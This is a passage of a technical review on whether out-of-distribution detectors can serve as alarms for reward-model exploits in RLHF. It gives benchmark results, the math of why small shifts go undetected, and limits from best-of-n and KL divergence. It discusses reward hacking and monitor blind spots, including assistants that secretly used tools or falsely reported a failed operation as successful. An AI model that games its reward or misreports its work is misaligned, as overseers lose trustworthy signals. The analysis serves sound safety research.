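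Other changes to training have not removed the gap either. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) trained the same network with cross-entropy, the standard objective, and with three alternatives that reward the network for placing similar pictures close together or for ranking them correctly. Cross-entropy gave the most consistent results on both near and far data, though the alternatives were competitive in some settings.

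A more accurate classifier is not necessarily a better detector. Zhang and colleagues compared a standard network that classified 76% of familiar photographs correctly with two newer designs that reached 81% and 82%, and the newer designs had no clear advantage at detection. However, a classifier built on DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled pictures, beat an ordinary classifier of the same size in every detection comparison, on both near and far shifts.

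### Early tests on text

Text has no benchmark as large as OpenOOD. In 2021, *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* compared two methods, perplexity under a small language model and the softmax probability of a classifier, on 14 pairs of familiar and novel datasets. In two pairs, the novel texts came from the same source as the familiar ones but belonged to new categories, which makes them near shifts. Perplexity scored 60.2% on news stories and 75.4% on encyclopedia entries, and softmax probability scored 78.9% and 88.8%. The other 12 pairs kept the task and changed the source, for example from film reviews to reviews of local businesses. Perplexity did better than softmax probability on 11 of these, with scores between 75.7% and 98.9%.

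Arora and colleagues also varied the size of a shift directly. They added unrelated text to film review sentences, using Wikipedia text for the familiar set and online comments for the novel set. As the added text grew from 25 to 200 words, perplexity separated the two sets better. This is useful evidence for the premise because only the amount of changed text varied.

Both methods did poorly on most of eight sets of deliberately difficult examples, including the edited film reviews and the padded sentences. Perplexity scored below 54% on seven of the eight, and softmax probability scored between 52% and 76%. The worst result was perplexity's 4.5% on pairs of sentences in which the second nearly copies the first but swaps in a word with the opposite meaning. Perplexity almost always ranked these pairs as more familiar than ordinary ones, because the repetition made them easy to predict despite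 the contradiction. A simple classifier trained on examples of these pairs scored 97.3%, so the text contained enough information to tell them apart from ordinary pairs.

### Newer language models

In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) tested two detectors meant to stop a specialized assistant from answering requests outside its subject. They used the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2, a family of Google language models.

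The first detector is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a text is under a copy of the model tuned on familiar text than under the original model. The second uses sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express each layer's activations as a few active features out of about 16,000. For each layer, the method removes features that are common in all text and keeps the ten strongest that remain. It then counts how often feature $i$ in one layer occurs with feature $j$ in the next across the familiar texts, and turns the counts into probabilities $p(j \mid i)$. A new text's novelty score is the average of $-\log p(j \mid i)$ over its pairs of features, so unusual pairs raise the score.

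For the far tests, the familiar data was 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups. The novel data was film reviews or sentence pairs from other collections. For the near tests, familiar and novel texts came from different categories of the same collection. AGNews, for example, contains four kinds of news story, and each kind was used in turn as the familiar data. The table gives AUROC.

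| Novel data | Feature transitions, 2B | Feature transitions, 9B | Likelihood ratio, 2B | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far: SST-2 (film review sentences) | 97.8% | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Far: MNLI (sentence pairs) | 97.0% | 97.6% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Far: RTE (sentence pairs) | 98.5% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Far: IMDB (film reviews) | 91.7% | 95.4% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Near: AGNews (average of four) | 92.0% | 85.3% | 76.5% | 75.3% |
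| Near: ROSTD (assistant requests) | 95.3% | 94.5% | 97.3% | 95.5% |
| Near: SNIPS (assistant requests) | 97.0% | 90.0% | 97.5% | 98.0% |
| Near: CLINC150 (assistant requests) | 73.9% | 83.6% | 86.6% | 84.9% |

Detectors did worse on near data on average, but the size of the drop varied widely. The likelihood ratio was almost perfect on far text and fell to about 76% on AGNews. It lost only about two points on SNIPS, where the familiar requests were about topics like music and books and the novel ones were about weather and restaurants. A developer who chose between the two detectors by their far results would pick the likelihood ratio, which did worse than the other on AGNews. Using the larger model improved the feature-transition method on CLINC150 but weakened it on the other three near sets.

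The result on CLINC150 is the most troubling one for a chat assistant. The dataset's familiar side covers 150 kinds of request, from banking questions to mechanical instructions, and an ordinary chat assistant answers questions on far more subjects than that. With the smaller model, the feature-transition method had to flag 83% of familiar requests to catch 95% of the novel ones. Shaheen and Mendelson explain that the features are coarser than the categories, so many different requests activate overlapping sets of features. When the familiar data covers so many subjects, few sequences of features look unusual.

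Some of the misses are due more to overlapping categories than to the detector, because a person could reasonably file the stories under either business or science and technology. When business was the familiar category, the science and technology stories that looked most familiar included reports on quarterly results at Gateway and Intel. When science and technology was the familiar category, the business stories that looked most familiar included Microsoft's new messaging software and a phone company's network upgrade.

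The Gemma-2 tests are also limited because the familiar data changes between the far tests and the near ones. AGNews may be harder than film reviews partly because a news category is harder to model than a discussion group. A cleaner comparison keeps the familiar data fixed and changes only the novel data.

### One familiar dataset, four distances

Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *AP-OOD*, using a model trained to summarize BBC news articles. They tested it on four kinds of novel text. Two are also news, one from CNN and the Daily Mail and the other from the 38 publications in the Newsroom collection. The other two, Reddit posts and casual chat dialogues, differ much more from BBC articles. The terms "near" and "far" fit these two groups fairly well, though the study doesn't call them that.

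Hofmann and colleagues also report how many novel texts each detector missed when it flagged 5% of familiar ones, so the detection rates here are measured. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the detection rate.

| Detector | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.0%, 8% | 86.4%, 36% | 98.6%, 98% | 99.8%, 99.8% |
| Nearest neighbor | 54.3%, 0.6% | 73.8%, 12% | 94.5%, 49% | 98.8%, 97% |
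| Perplexity of the summary | 41.7%, 22% | 52.9%, 21% | 82.6%, 52% | 77.9%, 53% |
| AP-OOD | 97.5%, 87% | 98.5%, 94% | 99.9%, 100% | 99.8%, 100% |

Mahalanobis distance did much worse on the near shift, as the premise implies. It caught nearly all the Reddit posts and chat dialogues but only 8% of the CNN and Daily Mail stories. Nearest neighbor did even worse on those stories, flagging 0.6% of them compared with 5% of the familiar BBC articles. An alarm built on it would therefore go off less often as these novel stories made up more of the text.

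The bell-curve conversion can also be far from the measured detection rates. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 69.0%, for which the conversion predicts a detection rate of 17%, about twice the measured rate. Perplexity had an AUROC of 41.7%, which is worse than chance, and the conversion predicts a detection rate of 3%, but perplexity caught 22% of the stories. Most of the stories' summaries must have had lower perplexity than usual, while a minority had very high perplexity. An alarm's developer therefore needs the detection rate at the intended threshold, since the rate implied by AUROC can be too high or too low.

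AP-OOD, the new method in the study, is the best evidence against the premise. The standard Mahalanobis approach averages the representations of all the tokens in a text and measures how far that average is from the average for familiar texts. Suppose every familiar text has one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), and every novel text has one at (−1, 1) and one at (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to (0, 0), so averaging hides the difference between them. AP-OOD instead learns several directions in which to compare texts and, for each direction, which tokens to give the most weight. It caught 87% of the CNN and Daily Mail stories, more than ten times as many as Mahalanobis distance did, without training on any novel text. Hofmann and colleagues used a general collection of web text only to choose the method's settings. They also found the method effective on Pythia-160M, a small language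 model of the same general type as those behind chat assistants.

On these news stories, then, much of the weakness came from the detector rather than from the stories' similarity to familiar ones. The improvement did not carry over fully to a second task, English-to-French translation. AP-OOD still had the best average AUROC there, but on one set of news sentences it scored 56.4% and flagged 5% of both the novel and the familiar sentences. Scoring sentences by the translation model's uncertainty about its word choices reached 71.0% on that set. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that good results on particular datasets may not show a general ability to detect novel text, because many plausible kinds remain untested.

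In translation, perplexity was competitive with methods based on internal representations, but in summarization it was clearly worse. Hofmann and colleagues explain that a sentence has few correct translations, so uncertainty suggests a problem, whereas an article has many good summaries, so some uncertainty is normal. Most questions to a chat assistant also have many good answers, which suggests that perplexity would be a weak detector there.

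### Novel inputs and optimized answers

All these text benchmarks test whether a detector can recognize unfamiliar inputs. Hofmann and colleagues scored the summaries that their model wrote, but the novelty still came from the articles it had to summarize. With a reward exploit, the prompt is usually familiar, and any novelty is in the policy's answer.

The results are still relevant because answers are inputs to the reward model. But an exploit about lisinopril and ibuprofen shares its subject, and probably most of its vocabulary, with good answers to the same question, so it may be closer to familiar data than a CNN story is to a BBC story. Optimization could also push answers further from familiar data, toward repeated phrases or rare tokens that no journalist would write. None of these benchmarks contains text that a policy learned to write because a reward model scored it highly.

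## Why a detector that catches large shifts misses small ones

The benchmark results may not carry over to reward exploits if detectors miss small shifts for reasons specific to photographs. But most of the causes researchers have found lie in how a detector combines many measurements into one score, and detectors do that in much the same way for text.

### One changed feature among 512

Suppose a network represents each answer with 512 numbers. Across familiar answers the numbers are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then a plain sum of squares:

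$$D_M^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_{512}^2$$

Each square has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the sum has a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1024} = 32$.

Now suppose an exploit moves the first feature up by 3 standard deviations and leaves the rest alone. For that feature the change is large, since only about one familiar answer in 740 is so high. But the average of $z_1^2$ rises only from 1 to 10, so the average squared distance rises by 9, from 512 to 521. The gap between a random exploited answer and a random familiar one averages 9, with a standard deviation of about 46, which gives

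$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{9}{46}\right) \approx 58\%$$

A detector that used $z_1$ alone would have an AUROC of $\Phi(3/\sqrt{2})$, or 98%. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it would catch 91% of these exploits, while a detector that used the full distance would catch about 9%.

Because the detector's score adds up squared distances, a shift of 3 standard deviations in one feature raises it by 9, while a shift of 30 raises it by 900. The detector catches nearly every case of the larger shift. Near cases can therefore be harder to detect than far ones even when the shifts differ only in size. Adding features makes small shifts harder still to detect, and with 4,096 features, the AUROC for a shift of 3 falls to 53%.

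The detector could instead check each feature separately and flag an answer if any feature is extreme. With 512 features, keeping the overall false alarm rate at 5% requires a threshold of about 3.9 standard deviations, and the detector then catches 23% of the exploits. This improves on 9% only because the shift lies along a single feature. A shift of the same size spread over 50 features would make none of them extreme.

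*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) states that when novel data differs from familiar data only in its mean, the AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector depends on the length of the shift after scaling, not its direction. A rule fitted only on familiar data has no examples of novel data, so it can't pick out the direction that separates the two, even though the features contain that information.

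Balachandran measured how much such detectors miss by comparing them with a linear classifier trained on labeled examples of familiar and novel data. The gap was largest in a text test where the novel items were posts about Mac hardware. The classifier had an AUROC of 88%, and the best of three detectors had 60%. On most near shifts the gap was only 2 to 10 points, compared with 40 in the 512-feature example, probably because real shifts move many features at once. The comparison is imperfect because the classifier and some of the detectors used different measurements of the same network. An earlier version of the paper reported that the gap grows as novel data gets nearer to familiar data. Balachandran retracted that claim after finding that the measure of nearness was itself a detector's score. With an independent measure, the correlation weakened from −0.79 to −0.035.

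### Ordinary variation that swamps the score

In the 512-feature example, the shift is hard to see because the other 511 features vary so much. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, try to subtract that variation. Their relative Mahalanobis distance compares an item with two sets of data:

$$\text{RMD}(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu) \;-\; (z-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (z-\mu_0)$$

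The mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ describe the familiar data, and $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ describe a broader background set. In the original version for classifiers, the first term is the distance to the nearest class, and the background is all the training data pooled. The two terms cancel wherever the familiar data and the background vary in the same way.

In the 512-feature example, suppose background answers have a standard deviation of 3 along the first feature and match familiar answers along the others. The 511 uninformative terms disappear, and the AUROC rises from 58% to 97%. But if the background has a standard deviation of 1 along the first feature, as the familiar answers do, that term disappears too and every answer scores zero. The method therefore needs a background that varies more than the familiar data along the features that distinguish novel answers.

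Ren and colleagues found the same kind of swamping in a real network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the novel data. The novel images stood out from familiar ones along the 120 directions in which the representations varied most. They looked like familiar images along the remaining directions, which still contributed much of the total score. Subtracting the background raised the AUROC from 75% to 81%.

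The table shows their results for larger networks pretrained on broad data, before and after fine-tuning on the familiar data's categories.

| Near-shift test | Stage | Plain distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 vs. CIFAR-10 photographs | Before fine-tuning | 67.2% | 79.9% |
| | After | 94.4% | 93.1% |
| CLINC150 assistant requests | Before fine-tuning | 75.5% | 92.0% |
| | After | 97.9% | 97.6% |
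| DNA sequences | Before fine-tuning | 48.5% | 60.4% |
| | After | 55.9% | 72.0% |

The advantage disappeared after fine-tuning, except on DNA. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already removed most of the features that familiar and novel items share, leaving little to subtract.

Written text usually has no classes, so Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, used general web text as the background for a model that summarizes BBC news. The relative distance raised the AUROC from 65% to 83% on CNN and Daily Mail articles. On Reddit posts, a far shift, there was less room for improvement, and the AUROC rose from 97% to nearly 100%. When they scored the model's summaries instead of the articles, even the plain distance reached 94% on CNN and Daily Mail. They attribute this to poor summaries, such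 as repetitive or irrelevant ones, looking very different from good ones. A detector would not have that advantage with a reward exploit that reads like a good answer.

In conversations with an assistant, a detector can also react more strongly to surface variation than to a change that matters. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, combined Mahalanobis distance with a guard model, a classifier trained to recognize unsafe conversations. They set the threshold so that the combination flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations. It then flagged 98% of harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili, but only 8.5% of conversations in which the assistant secretly used software tools. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's familiar data cut the false alarms to 7.6% without reducing average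 detection. Developers can thus correct for a source of harmless variation with a few examples, but they have to notice it first.

### Fluent text is probable text

Perplexity doesn't use distances, but it has a related weakness. A language model gives high probability to predictable text, and false statements can be just as predictable as true ones.

A common failure of the BBC summarizer on CNN articles, for example, was to give "All images are copyrighted" as the whole summary. The sentence is fluent and common on news sites, but it has nothing to do with the story. As a detector, the summarizer's perplexity was again worse than chance on CNN and Daily Mail articles, with an AUROC of 42%.

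The same study tested a model that translates English into French. Its perplexity had an AUROC of 66% on passages from the Koran, but only 36% on medical texts and 34% on texts about computing. On legal texts, no method exceeded about 51%, including both kinds of Mahalanobis distance. Nearly half of the distinct words in the legal texts appeared in the training data, the highest share of any test set. The model also translated the legal texts well, so missing them did little harm. A reward exploit could share as much vocabulary with the training data and still be a poor output.

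Perplexity does carry some information about quality. Ren and colleagues (2022) had people rate the summaries, then measured how well perplexity predicted the ratings, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. Perplexity scored 0.26 on BBC articles, 0.07 on chat dialogues and 0.30 across all the datasets. Adding the relative distance raised the overall score to 0.42, which still leaves most differences in quality unexplained.

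Averaging over the whole text makes an error of only a few words even harder to detect. Feng and colleagues found that perplexity worked best when many words were unusual, as in extremely flattering answers. Adding perplexity to the guard model raised the share of these answers it caught from 50% to 59%. In another set of conversations, the assistant used a nonexistent tool or falsely reported that a failed operation had succeeded. The guard model caught 0.6% of these on its own and 0.1% with perplexity. Perplexity didn't help because a few unusual words barely changed the average.

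*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a better language model would not solve the problem. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an item is novel depends on $p(x \mid \text{novel})/p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the item's probability under familiar data, and $p(x)$ alone doesn't determine that ratio. In the paper's example, each item is a single number. Familiar items follow a bell curve centered at 0, and novel ones follow a bell curve centered at 2. A model that fits the familiar data perfectly gives −2 and 2 the same novelty score and has an AUROC of 86%. A badly wrong model, centered far below zero, gives higher numbers higher novelty scores and reaches 92%.

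Reward optimization is an easier case in one respect, because the developer has both policies and can compute the density ratio for any answer. However, harmless habits can also become more common.

### Features that leave out the difference

In the examples so far, the features contained the information needed to detect novel inputs, but the score used it poorly. Li and colleagues argue that the features often lack this information. They trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, then used pictures of dogs as novel data. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 54%. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so it represented them almost identically.

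They separate this problem from a poor choice of distance by training a classifier on both familiar and novel items, using the features of networks trained on ImageNet-1K. They attribute any remaining error to missing information. Even for the largest network they tested, this error was over 5% on a difficult set of novel photographs. They call it irreducible, but the classifier was linear, and a more flexible one might have found differences it missed.

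Using the novel pictures to choose directions for the Mahalanobis distance improved AUROC by more than 10 points on average, which fits the dilution account. But the best directions for one novel dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them once and reuse them for every exploit.

Classifier confidence has a different flaw, because it measures uncertainty about which known label applies. A familiar photograph that shows two objects can have several correct labels, so the network's confidence can be low even though the photograph isn't novel. When the familiar data consisted of such photographs, confidence-based scores distinguished them from novel ones with an AUROC of only about 60%.

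Yang and colleagues, who introduced the adjacent test, prove a strict version of the claim about missing features. Suppose an input has two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the training task depends only on $x_1$. A representation $z$ that keeps everything the task needs and nothing else then satisfies

$$I(x_2; z) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. No detector that uses $z$ can do better than chance at noticing a change in $x_2$. Real networks compress less completely, so the theorem describes an extreme.

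A reward model is trained to predict which answer labelers prefer. If labelers can't tell a safe dose from a dangerous one, nothing in the training rewards the network for preserving the difference. The reward model scores both answers alike, and an alarm that uses its features misses the error for the same reason. In theory, the alarm that Miao and colleagues designed is especially likely to miss such errors, because its representation keeps only what predicts preferences. But an exploit that raises its score with a confident tone must change features that the reward model uses. The alarm could detect the unusual confidence even if it had no information about the dose.

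Reward models also start out as language models, which have learned a lot before anyone labels an answer. Evidence from pictures suggests that this earlier training helps only where it covered the relevant difference. Yang and colleagues tested a detector based on CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures. Its best AUROC was 81% on car models and 85% on dishes, but only 59% on facial expressions. Captions often name a car's make and model, whereas pictures captioned "angry" include things other than faces, such as a fist.

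### How far the critique reaches

Li and colleagues conclude that detecting novelty with networks trained only on familiar classes is misconceived and that no small change can fix it. They also doubt that adding an "anything else" category would solve the problem. In one test, the familiar classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the "anything else" examples were cups and skyscrapers. The network recognized bottles and cans as novel, but not hamsters or mice, which more closely resemble the familiar classes.

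Results on text are better. Ren and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to separate BBC articles from general web text. It had an AUROC of 99.7% on CNN and Daily Mail articles, although it had no labeled examples from that test set. General web text contains a lot of news, so this result agrees with the outlier exposure results, in which training examples helped most when they resembled the novel inputs in the test.

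Balachandran accepts that there is a gap between detectors and classifiers with labels, but finds it modest in most cases. The paper also shows that mistakes in building a test can exaggerate a failure. On a set of scanned documents, one detector scored 33% with memos as the novel class because its familiar data had included memos, so it correctly classed them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos and retrained the network, the same detector scored 91%.

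A novelty alarm could miss an exploit in use because the reference policy sometimes writes the exploit itself, so the reference answers may already contain it. A few copies would hardly change the mean and covariance used to compute a Mahalanobis distance. A score based on the single nearest neighbor is more vulnerable, because one close match is enough to make an exploit look familiar.

### A one-word falsehood in a long answer

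Suppose a 200-token answer about lisinopril and back pain should end by recommending acetaminophen as easier on the kidneys than ibuprofen, but the policy outputs "naproxen" instead of "acetaminophen". Naproxen is in the same drug class as ibuprofen and carries similar kidney risks, so one wrong word makes the advice dangerous.

If the reference policy gives "acetaminophen" a probability of one in five and "naproxen" one in 1,000, replacing the first with the second adds 5.3 nats to the answer's total negative log-probability, or 0.026 nats per token in a 200-token answer. Suppose each token's negative log-probability varies independently with a standard deviation of 1.5 nats. The average over 200 tokens then has a standard deviation of 0.11 nats, and perplexity has an AUROC of about 57%. In an 800-token answer, the AUROC would be 54%. Using the total instead of the average doesn't help,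 because six harmless extra tokens at 1 nat each would raise it more than the false word does.

Splitting the answer into ten passages of 20 tokens makes the wrong word stand out more within its own passage, where the AUROC is 71%. But any of the ten passages can trigger a false alarm, so each needs a stricter threshold. At an overall false alarm rate of 5%, the detector catches about 8% of the falsehoods with or without the split.

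All of this assumes that the false word is less probable than the true one. If the falsehood is a popular misconception, the reference policy may assign it a higher probability than the truth. The false answer will then have lower perplexity and appear more familiar than the true one.

A relative distance can help only if the painkiller recommended for people with kidney trouble varies more across the background texts than across the reference answers. It may well vary more in general web text, but so do topic, style and spelling, and those differences would make up most of the score.

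If a network represents both drugs simply as painkillers, a detector that uses its features has almost nothing to measure. A developer can test for this by collecting pairs of answers that differ only in whether one word, such as the drug's name, is right, and training a classifier on the network's features. If the classifier can tell the true answers from the false ones in new pairs, the features contain the information, and the developer can use the classifier to look for that kind of mistake. If even a flexible classifier fails, changing the distance formula won't help, and the detector requires a network that has learned the difference between the drugs.

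## How far optimization moves answers, and what that limits

Better features or a better distance formula can fix some of a detector's misses, but the detector doesn't cause all of them. If optimization barely changes how often each answer appears, even a perfect detector has little to detect. The small change also limits the damage, because a policy that behaves almost like the reference policy does almost the same amount of harm. Both limits depend on the density ratio, so "near" here means a low ratio.

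### What any detector can flag under best-of-n

Suppose a detector flags a share $a$ of the reference policy's answers, which makes $a$ its false alarm rate. Best-of-n picks from n reference answers, so it can return a flagged answer only if the detector flags at least one of the n. The chance that it flags none is $(1-a)^n$, and therefore

$$\text{share flagged} \;\le\; 1-(1-a)^n \;\le\; na$$

At a false alarm rate of 1%, the detection rate can be at most 3.9% for n = 4 and 14.9% for n = 16. This limit applies to every detector, even one that uses the exact output distributions of both policies.

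A simple detector that flags the 1% of answers with the highest reward scores reaches the cap. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes best-of-n in terms of rank. If a share $u$ of reference answers score below a given answer, that answer's density ratio is $nu^{n-1}$, which rises with the score and never exceeds $n$. At $n = 64$, the top 1% of reference answers supply 47% of the answers best-of-n returns. The reward score is therefore the best possible way to distinguish best-of-n's answers from reference answers, but it can't separate an exploit from a good answer that deserves the same score.

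*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that a best-of-n answer gets a higher reward than a fresh reference answer at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time. This is also the highest AUROC any detector can reach when distinguishing the two policies, which is 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16.

These limits apply to the returned answers as a whole, but a developer mainly wants to catch the exploits among them. If exploits make up a share $q$ of the returned answers, the detection rate for exploits is at most $na/q$, which may be no restriction at all. For example, the padded answers about ibuprofen made up 10% of the reference policy's output. If the reward model always scores padded answers higher, best-of-16 returns one 81% of the time. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate can flag at most 14.9% of all returned answers, so it misses at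 least four-fifths of the padded ones.

Answers without the kidney warning made up 0.1% of reference answers. Best-of-16 can raise their share to at most 1.6%, at which point $na/q$ is 10, or 1,000%, and doesn't limit the share a detector can catch. A detector that recognized exactly these answers would catch them all with a false alarm rate of only 0.1%. The best-of-n argument therefore supports the objection to novelty alarms only for exploits that are already common in the reference policy. If a detector misses a rare exploit, the cause is a weakness in the detector rather than this limit.

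### A limit based on KL divergence

In reinforcement learning, no fixed number like n limits the density ratio. What developers usually track is KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio. The data processing inequality turns this average into a limit on alarms. It states that two distributions can't become easier to tell apart when each item is replaced by a coarser description. Here the description is a single bit, flagged or not flagged. If the detector flags a share $a$ of reference answers and $p$ of optimized ones, and the KL divergence is $K$ nats, then

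$$p\log\frac{p}{a} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-a} \;\le\; K$$

At a false alarm rate $a$ of 1% and a KL divergence $K$ of 0.5 nats, at most about 22% of a policy's answers can be flagged. Once $K$ reaches $\ln(1/a) = \ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats, this limit disappears, and a policy could in principle produce only flagged answers.

For best-of-n, researchers long used the formula

$$K = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

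as if it were exact. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers and the reward model prefers one of them, the KL divergence can never exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit. For long answers the formula is very accurate. If no single answer has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 16 is less than 0.0005 nats.

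The table compares the two caps at a false alarm rate of 1%.

| n | Largest possible KL divergence | Cap from the best-of-n argument | Cap from KL alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 3.9% | 26% |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 14.9% | 55% |
| 100 | 3.62 nats | 63.4% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats | Over 99.9% | None |

KL gives the looser limit because it is an average. A policy limited to 0.64 nats could use all of it to make flagged answers 26 times as common, whereas best-of-4 can't make any answer more than four times as common.

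A related result limits AUROC. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves it for the problem of distinguishing machine-written text from human text, but the proof works for any two distributions:

$$\text{AUROC} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2} + TV - \frac{TV^2}{2}$$

$TV$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of answers. By Pinsker's inequality, $TV$ is at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. A KL divergence $K$ of 0.02 nats therefore limits AUROC to 59.5%, and one of 0.5 nats limits it to 87.5%.

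These figures are for single answers. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the total variation distance between two sources approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows. KL divergence adds across independent samples. At 0.05 nats per answer, an alarm that tests one answer at a time can flag at most 5.5% of them, but 100 answers total 5 nats, so that limit no longer applies to an alarm that tests the whole batch together.

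### How far training runs go

Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning. Best-of-n reaches a KL of about 6 nats at n = 1,000 and 10 nats at n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning used far more KL to achieve the same improvement, and without a KL penalty its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. At that rate, a run at 1 nat after 100 steps passes 4.6 nats around step 215 and reaches 25 nats at step 500.

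*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a more recent handbook for practitioners, gives a similar range, calling 3 to 10 nats healthy during training. This is a rule of thumb, not a measurement. At 3 nats, an alarm with a 1% false alarm rate could flag up to 77% of answers. Most of the range is above 4.6 nats, where the distance no longer limits the share of answers the alarm could flag. Over most of the range, then, the alarm's failure to go off can't be explained by how little the policy has moved.

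A training log can show KL divergence per token or for the whole answer, so developers have to check which. As *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) explains, the KL divergence of a whole answer is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. A log entry of 0.01 nats per token therefore amounts to 5 nats for a 500-token answer. The divergence can also be spread very unevenly across tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), which compares base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, sets a threshold for token-level divergence and notes that the average divergence among tokens below it, where the two models are already close, is typically far smaller than the threshold.

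KL divergence doesn't measure how badly a policy exploits its reward model, because the amount of drift that does damage varies. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual view, that exploitation gets worse when the policy drifts from the reward model's training data. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a training method without a reference policy moved three sizes of the Pythia language model by similar amounts, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely overoptimized while the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models showed no immediate collapse.

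A KL penalty may not help much. In Gao and colleagues' runs, it had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the true score at a given KL. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a judge model, with penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. A stronger judge found similar reward hacking at every weight.

Some methods deliberately let the policy move further from the original. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests reference resets, which periodically replace the reference policy in the penalty with the current policy. Resets gave better results than weakening the penalty, but with them the penalty limits only the distance since the last reset. Gao and colleagues suggest, as a simplifying assumption, that the square root of KL adds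 up over repeated rounds of training. If so, four rounds of 1 nat each end 16 nats from the original policy, even though the KL in the penalty term never exceeds 1 nat. An alarm fitted on the original reference answers is much more likely to detect this drift than one that the developer refits at each reset.

Exploits found by reinforcement learning may also tend to have low density ratios. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) finds that when many policies solve a new task equally well, reinforcement learning on the policy's own outputs tends toward those with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of example answers can end up arbitrarily far from that model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also measured smaller KL divergences after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning.

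Neither study is about exploits, but the same preference would favor bad habits that the reference policy already has. If a habit occurs in a share $b$ of reference answers, making it universal while changing nothing else produces a KL divergence of $\log(1/b)$ nats from the reference policy. The divergence is 2.3 nats for padding every answer, because 10% were already padded, 6.9 for always dropping the kidney warning, and 20.7 for always writing gibberish that had a probability of one in a billion. If all three earned the same reward, reinforcement learning would probably settle on padding. Each padded answer would then be ten times as likely as before, so an alarm with a 1% false alarm rate could flag at most 10% of them.

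### The same ratio limits harm

The objection's fourth premise is that the exploits an alarm misses do enough harm to matter. Give each answer a loss, which is zero if the answer is harmless and positive otherwise. The loss of the answer that best-of-n returns can't exceed the total loss of all n candidates, and on average that total is n times the reference policy's loss. So

$$\text{average loss under best-of-}n \;\le\; n \times \text{average loss under the reference policy}$$

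If the reference policy leaves out the kidney warning once in 1,000 answers, best-of-4 leaves it out at most four times in 1,000. This limit holds for any reward model, even one designed to favor answers without the warning. When n is small and a developer has tested the reference policy well, the limit is a good reply to the fourth premise.

Actual damage under best-of-n can be far below the limit. Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 candidates per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by reward score was at least as accurate as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in code generation. In the largest loss they describe there, using the InternLM2-7B reward model lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points between n = 1 and n = 32. That loss is serious, but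 much smaller than the 32-fold increase in errors that the limit allows.

KL divergence gives a weaker guarantee. If losses range from 0 to 1, the inequality for alarms also applies to harm, with average loss in place of the flagged share. A move of 0.5 nats can then raise a policy's average loss from 1% to 22%. The bound is tighter if losses on reference answers are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. In that case, a move of $K$ nats raises the average loss by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which is one standard deviation at 0.5 nats and three at 4.5 nats.

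Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the same inequality to limit how much optimization can improve true quality. They also prove a second limit, which depends on the number of human comparisons $M$. In their model, true rewards follow a bell curve, and a share $p$ of all possible responses is relevant to any one prompt. The improvement is then at most

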